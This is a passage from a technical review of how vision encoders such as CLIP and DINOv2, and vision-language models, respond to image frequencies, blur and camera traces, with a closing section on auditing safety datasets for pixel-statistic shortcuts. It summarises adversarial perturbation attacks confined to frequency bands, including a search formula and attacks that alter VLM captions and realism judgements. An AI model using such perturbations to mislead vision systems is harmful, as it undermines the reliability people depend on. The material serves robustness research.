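| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |

The last column shows that the trade-off is avoidable. AutoAugment applies a varied mixture of image transformations during training. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture, and this version beat ordinary training on every kind of damage they tested except pixelation. Some training methods make a model more robust to high-frequency noise but less robust to fog, whereas AutoAugment improved both.

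A more basic limit of heat maps is that a model's response to random waves does not always predict its response to a structured change in the same frequency band. In another experiment, they trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as real fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the heaviest real fog fell to 46%, compared with 74% after ordinary training. Fog and fog noise have the same average spectrum, but their waves line up differently.

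*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) applies a related noise test to 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training. Earlier work had found that people recognise objects through a channel about one octave wide (from one frequency to its double), and that ImageNet classifiers use a wider one. Noise that doesn't affect people can therefore disturb a classifier. Across the 48 models, the channel's centre frequency did not correlate with accuracy on any of the benchmarks.

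The method works even though an encoder has no labels of its own. Yin and colleagues also mapped how far the output of each intermediate layer moved, and this measurement requires only the output vectors before and after the change.

### Removing a band

Removing a frequency band from an image tests whether the model relies on it, whereas adding a wave tests whether that frequency disturbs the model. To remove a band, one takes the Fourier transform of the image, sets the coefficients in the band to zero and transforms back. Whether one does this before or after training makes a large difference.

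Filtering images before training measures how much information about the label a frequency band contains. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. Images with only low frequencies looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. Images with only high frequencies were nearly invisible to people, but accuracy was about 50%. So the fine detail in photographs contains a great deal of information about what they show, and a network can learn to use it.

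Filtering only the test images measures how much a trained model relies on a frequency band. Gavrikov and Keuper did this with cut-offs at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the spectrum, and divided accuracy on the filtered images by accuracy on the unfiltered ones. Even the model that did best on high-frequency images recognised only 9% of them on average. High frequencies do carry information about objects, but ordinary training does not produce a model that can recognise objects from them alone.

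In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) combined the two designs by training networks on one part of the spectrum and testing them on complete images. They split the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images into a low part, which carries coarse structure, inside a circle of radius r around the zero frequency, and a high part, which carries fine detail, outside it. Networks trained on the low part reached 62% accuracy on complete images at r = 4 and 77% at r = 16. Networks trained on the high part fitted at least 94% of their training images, but their accuracy on complete images was only 20% at r = 4 and close to the 10% expected from guessing at larger radii.

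The same paper is better known for eight CIFAR-10 pictures that seem to show the opposite. A ResNet-18 correctly classified each complete picture and its high-frequency part, which people can barely see, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. These examples show that a network can depend on fine detail, but not how often this happens, because Wang and colleagues selected them.

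The paper derives a conflict between accuracy and robustness from such cases. If a person gives the same label to an image and its low-pass version but the network does not, the network cannot be both accurate on that image and robust to every change up to the size of the removed part. The argument is valid, but the removed part may be much larger than the perturbations in most robustness tests. For a limit of 4/255, the conflict follows only if the low-pass version lies within that limit.

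The 48 models studied by Gavrikov and Keuper also suggest that relying on low frequencies does not make a model robust in every way. Models that did better on low-pass images tended to be more robust to adversarial perturbations, but performance on low-pass images had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted or artistically altered images. Models that did better on high-pass images tended to be more accurate on all three but less robust to adversarial perturbations. The gains levelled off or reversed beyond a certain point, and Gavrikov and Keuper warn that shared quirks of the datasets could explain them.

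How much a band matters also depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) randomly deleted frequencies in one band from the training images, then tested the trained networks on normal images. Deleting 90% of the lowest quarter lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting nearly all of the highest quarter made little or no difference except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the finest wave spans two pixels. If a four-metre car fills the frame, two pixels cover about 25 centimetres of it. A conclusion about "high frequencies" from CIFAR-10 may therefore not hold for larger photographs.

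Removing a frequency band can overstate or understate how much a model relies on it. A high-pass image looks unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it for that reason alone. A model may also use two bands that contain the same information, in which case removing either one changes little and both look unimportant.

### Taking the gradient at each frequency

A complete heat map for a 224-pixel image requires about 25,000 runs of the model, one for each distinct wave. If the model's parameters are available, a single calculation approximates the whole map. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly, and its Fourier transform gives the same information for each wave. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) defines a model's Fourier sensitivity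 in this way.

The gradient of the checkerboard score from the previous section is a checkerboard, so its Fourier transform is nonzero only at the highest frequency.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* uses a variant called spectral gradient magnitude:

$$S(u,v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial |F(u,v)|}\right\|\,\right]$$

|F(u, v)| is the amplitude of a wave already in the image, 𝓛 is the classification loss, and 𝔼 is the average over images. The derivative describes what happens when that wave becomes slightly stronger without moving. But a new wave added to the image can also shift the existing one sideways, changing its phase φ. For a small wave of any phase, the largest possible rate of change is

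$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{1}{A}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \varphi}\right)^2}, \qquad A = |F(u,v)|$$

Spectral gradient magnitude contains only the first term. It can therefore underestimate sensitivity to the position of edges, which depends on phase.

Maiya and colleagues used gradients to challenge the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Without adversarial training, gradients were strongest at high frequencies in CIFAR-10 networks but at low to middle frequencies in TinyImageNet and ImageNet networks. The pattern held for two convolutional architectures and for shrunken copies of the larger images, so they attributed it to the dataset alone. But in later work, *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the frequencies of perturbations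 depend on both the dataset and how much the model relies on each frequency band, and Krishnamachari and colleagues found that Fourier sensitivity varies with dataset, training method and architecture.

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* seems to contradict Maiya and colleagues, because it finds that CLIP's gradients on ImageNet lie mostly at middle to high frequencies. These bands contained 90.2%, 89.0% and 89.3% of the gradient energy in three CLIP encoders, and 94.8% in the 336-pixel version that LLaVA uses.

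Part of the contradiction may come from different definitions of "low" frequency. Maiya and colleagues divide the spectrum into 64 cells and call the lower half "low", which on a 224-pixel image includes waves with up to about 84 cycles across the image. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* gives 0 to 30 as an example of a low band. If those numbers also count cycles across the image, a wave with 60 cycles is low-frequency in the first paper and middle-to-high in the second.

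The 90% figure is also less striking than it looks, because most frequencies are not low. The comparison of encoders does not give the boundary of its low band, but the paper uses a filter with a radius of 40 elsewhere. A circle of that radius covers 10% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image and 4.5% in a 336-pixel one. If the boundary was there, a gradient equally strong at every frequency would have 90% of its energy outside the circle at 224 pixels and 95.5% at 336, almost exactly as measured. CLIP would then be about equally sensitive to a small wave of any frequency, rather than favouring fine detail over coarse structure.

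Gradients describe only very small changes. The rule that refuses when rounded brightness is odd has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, yet changing the brightness by one level reverses its answer. A very confident classifier also has a small gradient, but a larger perturbation may still change its label.

### Searching for the worst perturbation in one band

To find out how much damage a band allows, one has to search it. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* looks for the perturbation δ that moves CLIP's vector f(x) furthest:

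$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; 1 - \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x + \delta_k)\big), \qquad \delta_k = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(M_k \odot \mathcal{F}(\delta))$$

The mask M_k keeps band k and sets every other frequency to zero, so δ_k is the part of δ in that band. The search repeatedly follows the gradient uphill while keeping δ within the limit ε. Perturbations in low bands moved the vector only slightly, especially with limits below 4/255, while those in middle and high bands moved it far. To do as much damage as a higher-band perturbation at 2/255, a low-band one needed a limit of about 16/255, which left visible wavy marks on the picture.

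Maiya and colleagues had earlier measured the accuracy of classifiers under attacks confined to each of 64 frequencies. High-frequency attacks worked best on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and low-frequency attacks worked best on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training did not reverse the order on TinyImageNet or ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* also reports that TinyImageNet networks are most vulnerable at low frequencies, but it found CIFAR-10 networks vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues also report that people could not see low-frequency perturbations of up to 4/255 on the larger images. This is compatible with the waves being visible on CLIP's images, because those perturbations were four times as strong.

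It is hard to limit both the frequency band and the size of a perturbation. Many attacks change each pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a smooth wave, this produces a square wave, which has 19% of its energy at higher odd multiples of the original frequency. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this leakage in their experiments. The formula for CLIP avoids it by applying the frequency mask last, but limits the size of δ before masking. Filtering a square wave of height ε down to its original frequency gives a smooth wave with peaks of 1.27ε, so the perturbation that reaches the encoder can exceed the stated limit.

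The number of frequencies in each band also matters, because a band with more frequencies gives the search more waves to combine. Suppose the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies, and 10% of them count as low. For small perturbations with a fixed total energy, the damage is proportional to the square root of the number of frequencies available. The low band has one-ninth as many frequencies as the high band, so it would need a perturbation √9 = 3 times as large to do the same damage. This could account for a good part of the eightfold difference between 16/255 and 2/255, though probably not all of it. Comparing bands with equal numbers of frequencies would show how much of the difference is due to band size.

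*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* offers a mathematical reason for the difference, which is that the direction that increases the damage opposes the direction that keeps the perturbation δ low-frequency. Its derivation ends with −‖JPδ‖² < 0, where P is a high-pass filter and J is the encoder's response to small changes. This inequality holds for every encoder whose output responds at all to the high-frequency part of δ, so it does not explain why CLIP in particular would be fragile at high frequencies.

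A search can also miss a damaging perturbation, so failing to find one does not show that none exists.

### Why CLIP can survive blurring and still be fragile

In its clearest experiment on CLIP, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* used three versions of 1,000 ImageNet images: clean, with random Gaussian noise, and with adversarial perturbations. It passed each version through low-pass filters of decreasing radius and compared CLIP's vectors before and after filtering. For clean images, the vectors remained similar even under heavy filtering. Random noise of up to 4/255 made almost no difference. For adversarial images, the similarity fell sharply as soon as the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even when the perturbation was only 1/255. The same pattern appeared on 15 other datasets, with 300 images from each, and the paper bases a defence on it.

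The perturbation had shifted CLIP's vector before filtering, and the shifted vector misrepresented the image's content. The filter then removed much of the perturbation, so the collapse does not mean that CLIP failed to encode the content.

These results may look inconsistent, since CLIP seems both to ignore fine detail and to be at its mercy. They are compatible because reliance and sensitivity are different quantities. Suppose a score for "dog" is the sum of two parts:

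$$s = w_c\,x_c + w_f\,x_f$$

Here x_c is the strength of a coarse outline, x_f is the strength of fine fur texture, and w_c and w_f are their weights. Suppose a typical dog photograph has x_c = 100 and x_f = 5, and the weights are w_c = 1 and w_f = 4. The score, w_c x_c + w_f x_f, is then 120. Removing the texture lowers it to 100, while removing the outline lowers it to 20, so by this measure the model recognises dogs mainly by shape. But to bring the score down to zero, an attacker must change the outline by 120 units or the texture by only 30. Sensitivity to a feature is its weight, and reliance is that weight multiplied by the amount of the feature normally present. Because natural photographs contain little fine detail, a model can be very sensitive to it without relying on it much.

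Another reason random noise has little effect is that its individual changes mostly cancel out. A 224×224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. If a score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal magnitude, an attacker can choose the sign of each change so that all the effects add up. This moves the score about 388 times as far as typical random noise of the same size (388 is the square root of 150,528). CLIP is not linear, but the calculation shows how noise of 4/255 can be harmless when an adversarial perturbation of 1/255 is not.

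The paper attributes the stability of clean images to shape bias, a tendency to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. The filtering test does not establish this, because low frequencies are not the same as shape. Researchers usually measure shape bias with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The score is the fraction of answers matching the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture, and people average 0.96. Among the models Gavrikov and Keuper tested, performance on low-pass images correlated only moderately with shape bias (r = 0.66). A standard ResNet-50 kept 63% of its accuracy on low-pass images but had a shape bias of 0.21, while a model trained on artistically restyled pictures kept 56% and had a shape bias of 0.81.

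A small change in the vector may also remove distinctions that matter. When *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested a simple low-pass filter as a rival defence, CLIP's accuracy on clean images fell only from 97.5% to 96.9% on STL10, which has ten broad classes such as cat and ship. On Stanford Cars, where the classes are individual car models, it fell from 65.2% to 54.0%. Telling two medicine labels apart is more like telling apart two car models than a cat and a ship.

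CLIP is also vulnerable to colour changes across the whole image. In the same paper, an attack of this kind cut CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%, and the effect persisted after low-pass filtering. Unlike the other attacks, it was not limited to changing each pixel by at most 4/255, so its strength is not comparable with theirs, but it shows that an encoder can fail badly through low-level statistics that are not high-frequency.

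For refusals, the results on random noise and blur may matter more than those on attacks. If blurring a photograph barely changes the encoder's output, the blur is unlikely to stop the language model from refusing. However, these experiments compared a single vector that summarises the whole image. A VLM's language model usually receives a separate vector for each patch, and these could change more.

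### Effects on captions and judgements of authenticity

In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested complete VLMs by searching for barely visible changes in one frequency band that would alter what a model wrote about an image. They asked five models from the Qwen and BLIP-2 families to rate from 0 to 10 how likely a picture was to be a real photograph, and to write a caption. The images came from five collections of photographs and five of AI-generated pictures.

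The table gives the results for their main model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Caption change is 1 minus the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the captions before and after, so 0 means no measurable change in meaning.

| Images | Band changed | Mean realism score | Judged real | Caption change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 8.38 | 90.8% | – |
| Photographs | Middle | 8.01 | 93.5% | 0.17 |
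| Photographs | High | 7.76 | 86.6% | 0.13 |
| AI-generated | None | 6.59 | 82.8% | – |
| AI-generated | Middle | 6.61 | 83.7% | 0.15 |
| AI-generated | High | 6.87 | 86.8% | 0.09 |

The average effects on realism are small, and the model was poor at this task to begin with, classifying 83% of the generated pictures as real. Some individual results were much larger. The share of CIFAR-10 photographs that Qwen2-VL-7B classified as real fell from 89% to 72%. On Flickr30k, which contains everyday photographs, the share fell from 78% to 23% for BLIP-2 with 6.7 billion parameters, but only from 99% to 91% for the smaller BLIP-2 model. One VLM's sensitivity therefore does not reliably predict another's, even within a family.

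Captions changed moderately. Vice and colleagues aimed for a caption change of 0.5, but the average change for Qwen2-VL-7B ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across the ten collections. Its captions for photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, became about six tokens shorter, though the change varied widely between photographs.

The researchers conclude that high frequencies matter more for judging realism and middle frequencies more for captions. But they selected the high-frequency changes for their effect on realism and the middle-frequency changes for their effect on captions, and the high band was more than seven times as wide, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the band. The comparison also lacks random changes of the same size, which would show how much of the effect came from the search and how much from disturbing the band.

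They also conclude that the models' reasoning depends on low-level image structure more than on meaning. This overstates the caption results, since most captions kept much of their original meaning. When a model judges whether a photograph is real, fine detail may be relevant evidence, because image generators can leave traces in the high frequencies, and forensic tools look for them there. Grain and sharpness are seldom evidence that a request is harmful, so a model that relied on them to decide whether to refuse would usually be using a shortcut.

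## How architecture and pretraining shape what an encoder keeps

A model can use grain or sharpness as a shortcut only if the encoder's output retains some information about them. This depends partly on the encoder's design and partly on what its pretraining rewarded.

### Patch size and resolution

A photograph shrunk to 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 waves across its width, and one shrunk to 336 pixels can hold 168. The encoder then multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a vector. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer with patches 14 pixels wide, turns 588 numbers into 1,024, so this step can preserve everything. CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model with patches 32 pixels wide, turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must discard at least three quarters of the directions in which a patch can vary. Training determines which ones, and fine detail is likely to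 be among them because it varies least in natural photographs.

After this step, the encoder works with a grid of vectors. For a 224-pixel image, ViT-L/14's grid is 16 by 16, which can represent at most 8 cycles across the image. All finer detail has to be encoded within the individual vectors. For example, a wave with 60 cycles across the image has a wavelength of less than four pixels, so it repeats several times within one patch, and that patch's vector can record its presence.

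In research on these encoders, "high-frequency" can therefore mean either fine detail in the pixels or rapid change from one patch to the next. A checkerboard of single-pixel squares covering the whole image has the highest possible pixel frequency, but every 14-pixel patch contains an identical piece of it. It therefore adds the same amount to every patch's vector and has a frequency of zero across the grid of patches.

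### Self-attention as averaging

Self-attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information between patches. It applies a linear transformation to each patch's vector, then replaces each one with a weighted average of them all, using positive weights that add up to 1. In 2022, two groups argued that this averaging makes self-attention a low-pass filter.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeated averaging of this kind removes all differences between patches, whatever the weights are. Suppose two patches have the values 3 and 1, and each layer replaces a patch's value with 70% of that value plus 30% of the other patch's. After one layer, the values are 2.4 and 1.6. Their mean is still 2, but their distance from it has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. After 12 layers, that distance is less than 0.00002.

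Real transformers also add each layer's input back to its output through a residual connection. Wang and colleagues concluded that this slows the loss of high frequencies but that their dilution with depth remains "inevitable". Their bound on the rate of loss weakly supports this conclusion, because it guarantees shrinkage only when the weights of the linear transformation are small.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that it is not inevitable. They analysed a simplified layer with fixed weights, in which each pattern across the patches grows or shrinks by a factor of

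$$1 + \lambda_H \lambda_A$$

Here λ_A is an eigenvalue of the averaging matrix, and λ_H is an eigenvalue of the linear transformation. In the example, λ_A is 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the difference between the patches.

| Layer | Mean multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Difference relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With residual connection, λ_H = 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
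| With residual connection, λ_H = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the difference grows relative to the mean, so the layer sharpens instead of smoothing. Dovonon and colleagues then measured real models and found that four vision transformers trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, but a small one trained on CIFAR became less smooth. So smoothing is common in practice, but it depends on what the model has learned.

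Measurements in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) support the description of attention as a low-pass filter. Park and Kim took the Fourier transform of the grid of vectors after each step of a vision transformer. Attention almost always weakened the high frequencies, except in the early layers, while the small networks that process each patch separately strengthened them. The researchers also added random noise to the images in one narrow frequency band at a time. The transformer's accuracy fell most under low-frequency noise, while a ResNet's fell most under high-frequency noise.

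Two other comparisons from 2022 support this. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, a standard vision transformer did better than a ResNet on low-pass images but worse than convolutional networks on high-pass ones. Transformers with convolution-like steps or patches at several scales did better on the high-pass images. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* found that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than vision transformers do.

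These comparisons concern frequency across pixels, whereas the theorem concerns frequency across the grid of patches and counts everything except the mean as high-frequency. Even the division between a bright sky and dark ground is high-frequency in this sense. Conversely, averaging across patches preserves the checkerboard's contribution, because it is the same in every patch. The theorem therefore does not imply that deep encoders lose fine texture.

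### Reading band energy from each layer

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested directly how much information about an image's frequencies each stage of an encoder makes available. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO. They converted each image to greyscale, took its Fourier transform, divided the nonzero frequencies into 12 bands and calculated each band's share of the image's energy. They then kept the encoders fixed and trained a linear probe, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to predict each share from the encoder's output. Their score, accessibility, is the correlation between predicted and true shares on the 20% of images held out from training.

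They tested two versions of CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder from Meta trained on images without captions. The table gives the mean accessibility over all 12 bands on ImageNet.

| Encoder | After patch step | Middle layer | Last layer | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

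Accessibility peaks in the middle of the network and is 17% to 27% lower by the last layer across both image collections. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the variance explained (the square of the correlation) drops from about 51% to 27%. The fall is roughly the same in every band, whereas the high bands would have fallen most if the later layers acted as a low-pass filter on the picture.

The final output of CLIP is also shorter than the vector in its last layer: 768 numbers instead of 1,024 in ViT-L/14, and 512 instead of 768 in ViT-B/32. Some loss would be expected from that alone. To separate it from any effect of training, Kitessa and Zhao compared CLIP's learned projection with 20 random ones to the same length. Writing α_k for the accessibility of band k, z_V for the vector in the last layer and z for the vector under test, they define

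$$\mathrm{SDR}_k(z) = \frac{\alpha_k(z_V) - \alpha_k(z)}{\alpha_k(z_V)}, \qquad \mathrm{RSL}_k(z) = \mathrm{SDR}_k(z) - \overline{\mathrm{SDR}}{}_k^{\,\mathrm{rand}}$$

SDR is the relative loss of accessibility. RSL, the residual spectral loss, is that loss minus the average loss under the random projections. For CLIP's final projection, RSL stayed within about 0.035 of zero in every band, so training to match images to captions had not made the projection preserve some frequencies better than others.

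DINOv2 behaved differently, losing accessibility in every band between its last layer and its final output. The last-layer figure comes from the average of the patch vectors, while the final output is the summary token, a single extra vector that collects information from the whole image. Although both have 768 numbers, RSL was about 0.22 at low to middle frequencies and about 0.10 at high ones. For this encoder, a VLM that uses the patch vectors has more frequency information available than one that uses only the summary token.

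The low scores after the patch step are less informative, because a linear probe would do badly there even if the patch vectors had preserved every pixel. Kitessa and Zhao averaged the patch vectors, which at this stage are still linear functions of the pixels, while energy is a squared quantity. Swapping light and dark in the striped row of pixels from the first section changes the sign of every linear score but leaves the energy the same. Kitessa and Zhao instead attribute the low scores to the patches, which they say are too small to capture relationships across the image and act as a low-pass filter. The scores may rise later because the network converts the information into a form that a linear probe can use.

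The probes can also succeed without reading detail. Photographs of forests contain more fine detail than photographs of clear sky, so a probe could predict part of the energy from the subject alone. For the later stages of CLIP, the probes used only the summary token, and the patch vectors that most VLMs receive could hold more or less detail than that token.

### Matching images against filling in gaps

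The three encoders above had similar curves despite different training, but the training objective makes a large difference in other respects. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training an encoder without labels. Contrastive training gives the model two altered versions of the same picture and rewards it for producing similar vectors for them and different vectors for other pictures. Masked-image training hides some patches of a picture and rewards the model for reconstructing them. The model needs local texture to fill in a missing patch of a dog's fur, but not to match two versions of the dog's picture.

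The main comparison used two ViT-B/16 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, one with contrastive training (MoCo v3) and one with masked training (SimMIM). In the later layers of the contrastive model, attention spread across the whole object and was nearly the same whichever patch it started from, and the patch vectors became more alike. In the masked model, attention stayed local and the vectors stayed distinct. The contrastive model's grid of patch vectors also had much weaker high frequencies than the masked model's.

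High-frequency noise and changes to object texture both reduced the masked model's accuracy much more than the contrastive model's. Linear classifiers trained on each layer worked better with the masked model's early layers and with the contrastive model's late ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) gives a matching proof that masked training learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive training collapses to global ones.

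CLIP is also trained contrastively, but it matches images to captions instead of to other versions of the same image, so Park and colleagues' findings on MoCo v3 may not apply to it.

### Shape and texture in CLIP

*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) measured shape bias with the conflicting pictures described in the previous section. It compared 84 CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. The CLIP models, including those built on convolutional networks, had the strongest shape bias of the three groups. Model size did not explain the difference, since of two models trained on the same 80 million images, the larger ViT-L/14 scored 0.54 and the smaller ViT-B/32 scored 0.63.

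Fine-tuning could remove much of the bias, depending on the loss.

| Encoder | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ImageNet labels | Fine-tuned on ImageNet with a contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.575 | 0.401 | 0.561 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.473 | 0.345 | 0.448 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning used ImageNet images, so the images alone did not cause the drop. Tu and colleagues suggest that matching images to text sustains the shape bias. Their results support calling CLIP more shape-biased than other models, but not always shape-biased in absolute terms, since ViT-B/16 classified images by texture more often than by shape even before fine-tuning.

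Fine-tuning resolution also affected shape bias. Tu and colleagues compared seven pairs of CLIP models, with one model in each pair fine-tuned on ImageNet at 224 pixels and the other at 336 or 384. In every pair, the higher-resolution model had the lower shape bias, by 0.06 to 0.12. For a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, shape bias was 0.45 at 224 pixels and 0.33 at 384. The higher-resolution models matched the others on ordinary ImageNet images or beat them by up to two percentage points, but were one to six points less accurate on pictures with altered textures. Higher resolution makes more texture available, and training on class labels evidently leads the model to use it.

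Developers have raised the input resolution of VLMs to help them read small text. By analogy, this could make their encoders rely more on texture. The analogy may not hold, though, because VLMs are trained to give correct answers in words rather than to predict ImageNet labels, and the contrastive result suggests that the loss matters a great deal.

### Traces of cameras and image processing

An encoder that favours shape over texture may still keep the texture in its output vector. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for information that is useless for recognising objects and often invisible to people. They altered images from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and trained linear classifiers to identify the alteration from the encoder's output. They used six JPEG compression settings,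 three levels of sharpening, three amounts of resizing and four resizing methods. This is stronger evidence than the energy probes because they assigned the settings to training images at random, so a classifier could not guess them from the subject.

Among 47 encoders tested, including CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, image-text encoders retained the most information about how an image had been processed. On ImageNet, classifiers using their outputs could exceed 80% accuracy in identifying JPEG compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing, compared with 17%, 33% and 33% for guessing. Some convolutional networks trained on labels also did well, while encoders trained on images alone generally did worst. The resizing method was the hardest to identify for every encoder.

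The vectors also contain information about the camera. The researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph so that classifiers couldn't rely on what it showed. Classifiers could still identify the manufacturer from the remaining border more than 20% of the time with every image-text encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The researchers also used whole photographs to measure the share of an image's ten nearest neighbours that came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not). It was 70% for the 336-pixel version of CLIP that LLaVA uses, 59% for a SigLIP model and 54% for a DINOv2 model.

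These traces can change judgements about content. Ramos and colleagues classified test images by the labels of the most similar training images. When the training images were all processed differently from the test image, or their processing varied at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when they were all processed the same way as the test image. But for certain encoders and kinds of processing, accuracy changed considerably when processing was tied to content. In one such test, images of the wrong classes shared the test image's JPEG settings and images of the right class did not. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

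To test the effect of the camera, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, the encoder had to rank the other photograph of the same subject first in a collection. An encoder that was nearly perfect when the distracting photographs came from the other type of camera could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query.

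CLIP keeps traces of an image's processing and camera, although Park and colleagues' account of contrastive training might suggest that it would discard them. The likely reason is a difference in how training alters the images. MoCo v3 and DINOv2 learn to match versions of a picture that differ in colour and sharpness, so their training rewards ignoring those differences. Training on captions provides little such pressure. To test this, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blurring, both from scratch and from an existing model. These alterations greatly reduced how well classifiers could identify the processing and how much the processing affected judgements of content. They reduced the camera traces less consistently. Alterations cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP retains less about JPEG compression than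 some other image-text encoders, even though its training doesn't alter images so heavily.

Only some of these traces are high-frequency. Sharpening mostly changes fine detail, but a camera also affects colour and contrast, and some of the JPEG settings differ only in how coarsely they store colour.

### What reaches the language model

The encoder in a standard VLM processes the image without access to the question, so the language model receives the same image tokens whether the user asks for a description of the scene or for the small print on a label. *HAFI-VLM* argues that this is a serious limitation, because encoders also divide their output among frequencies in a nearly fixed way. For each layer, it calculates the share of energy in low, middle and high frequencies across the grid of patch vectors. CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labels had clearly different profiles,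 but each encoder's profile was almost the same on six very different benchmarks. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, hardly changed the profile. The paper calls this "spectral response rigidity".

With 14-pixel patches, the finest wave in these profiles is 28 pixels long, so the vectors' record of finer detail could change even if the profile stays fixed. The experiment by Ramos and colleagues suggests that this record can change, at least when training deliberately varies colour and sharpness.

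The paper's remedy adds a second pathway, which computes frequency components directly from the pixels and feeds them into the encoder according to the question. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and 68.5% with the pathway. It still scored 67.6% when the pathway ignored the question, so most of the gain came from the added detail itself. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only one point, from 85.2% to 86.2%. Without the adjustment to the first layers of LLaVA's language model, its score was just 58.9%, so the extra detail in the image tokens helped only once the language model had been adjusted to use it.

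If a linear classifier can identify JPEG compression from an encoder's output, safety fine-tuning on the same output could probably teach a language model to do so too, even if compression contributes almost nothing to recognising objects. This assumes that the patch vectors carry similar traces, since Ramos and colleagues used one vector per image in their tests.

Gemma 3 averages its patch vectors in groups of 16. A trace that is similar in every patch, such as grain or heavy compression, survives this largely intact, but a letter that occupies one patch is mixed with the 15 neighbouring patches. A language model could therefore detect that a photograph is grainy more easily than it could read "bleach" on a bottle in it. Graininess would become a useful shortcut for deciding when to refuse only if the harmful and harmless images in the safety data differ in how grainy they are.

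## Checking whether safety data can be solved from pixel statistics

Before fine-tuning a model, a researcher can check whether the dataset's harmful and harmless images differ in grain, colour or size. If a simple rule based on pixel statistics predicts the labels, the model will probably learn that shortcut early in fine-tuning.

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five public datasets in this way. Each record has an image, a request and a label of safe or unsafe. Ideally, the label depends on the image and the request together. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food has spoiled.

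### How the audit works

The audit begins with a linear classifier that predicts whether an image is safe or unsafe using only normalised colour values on a coarse grid. The classifier cannot recognise objects from these values. The researchers test it on images not used for training and measure AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unsafe image higher than a random safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

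The next step uses the labels alone. It measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once the image is known, a quantity called conditional entropy:

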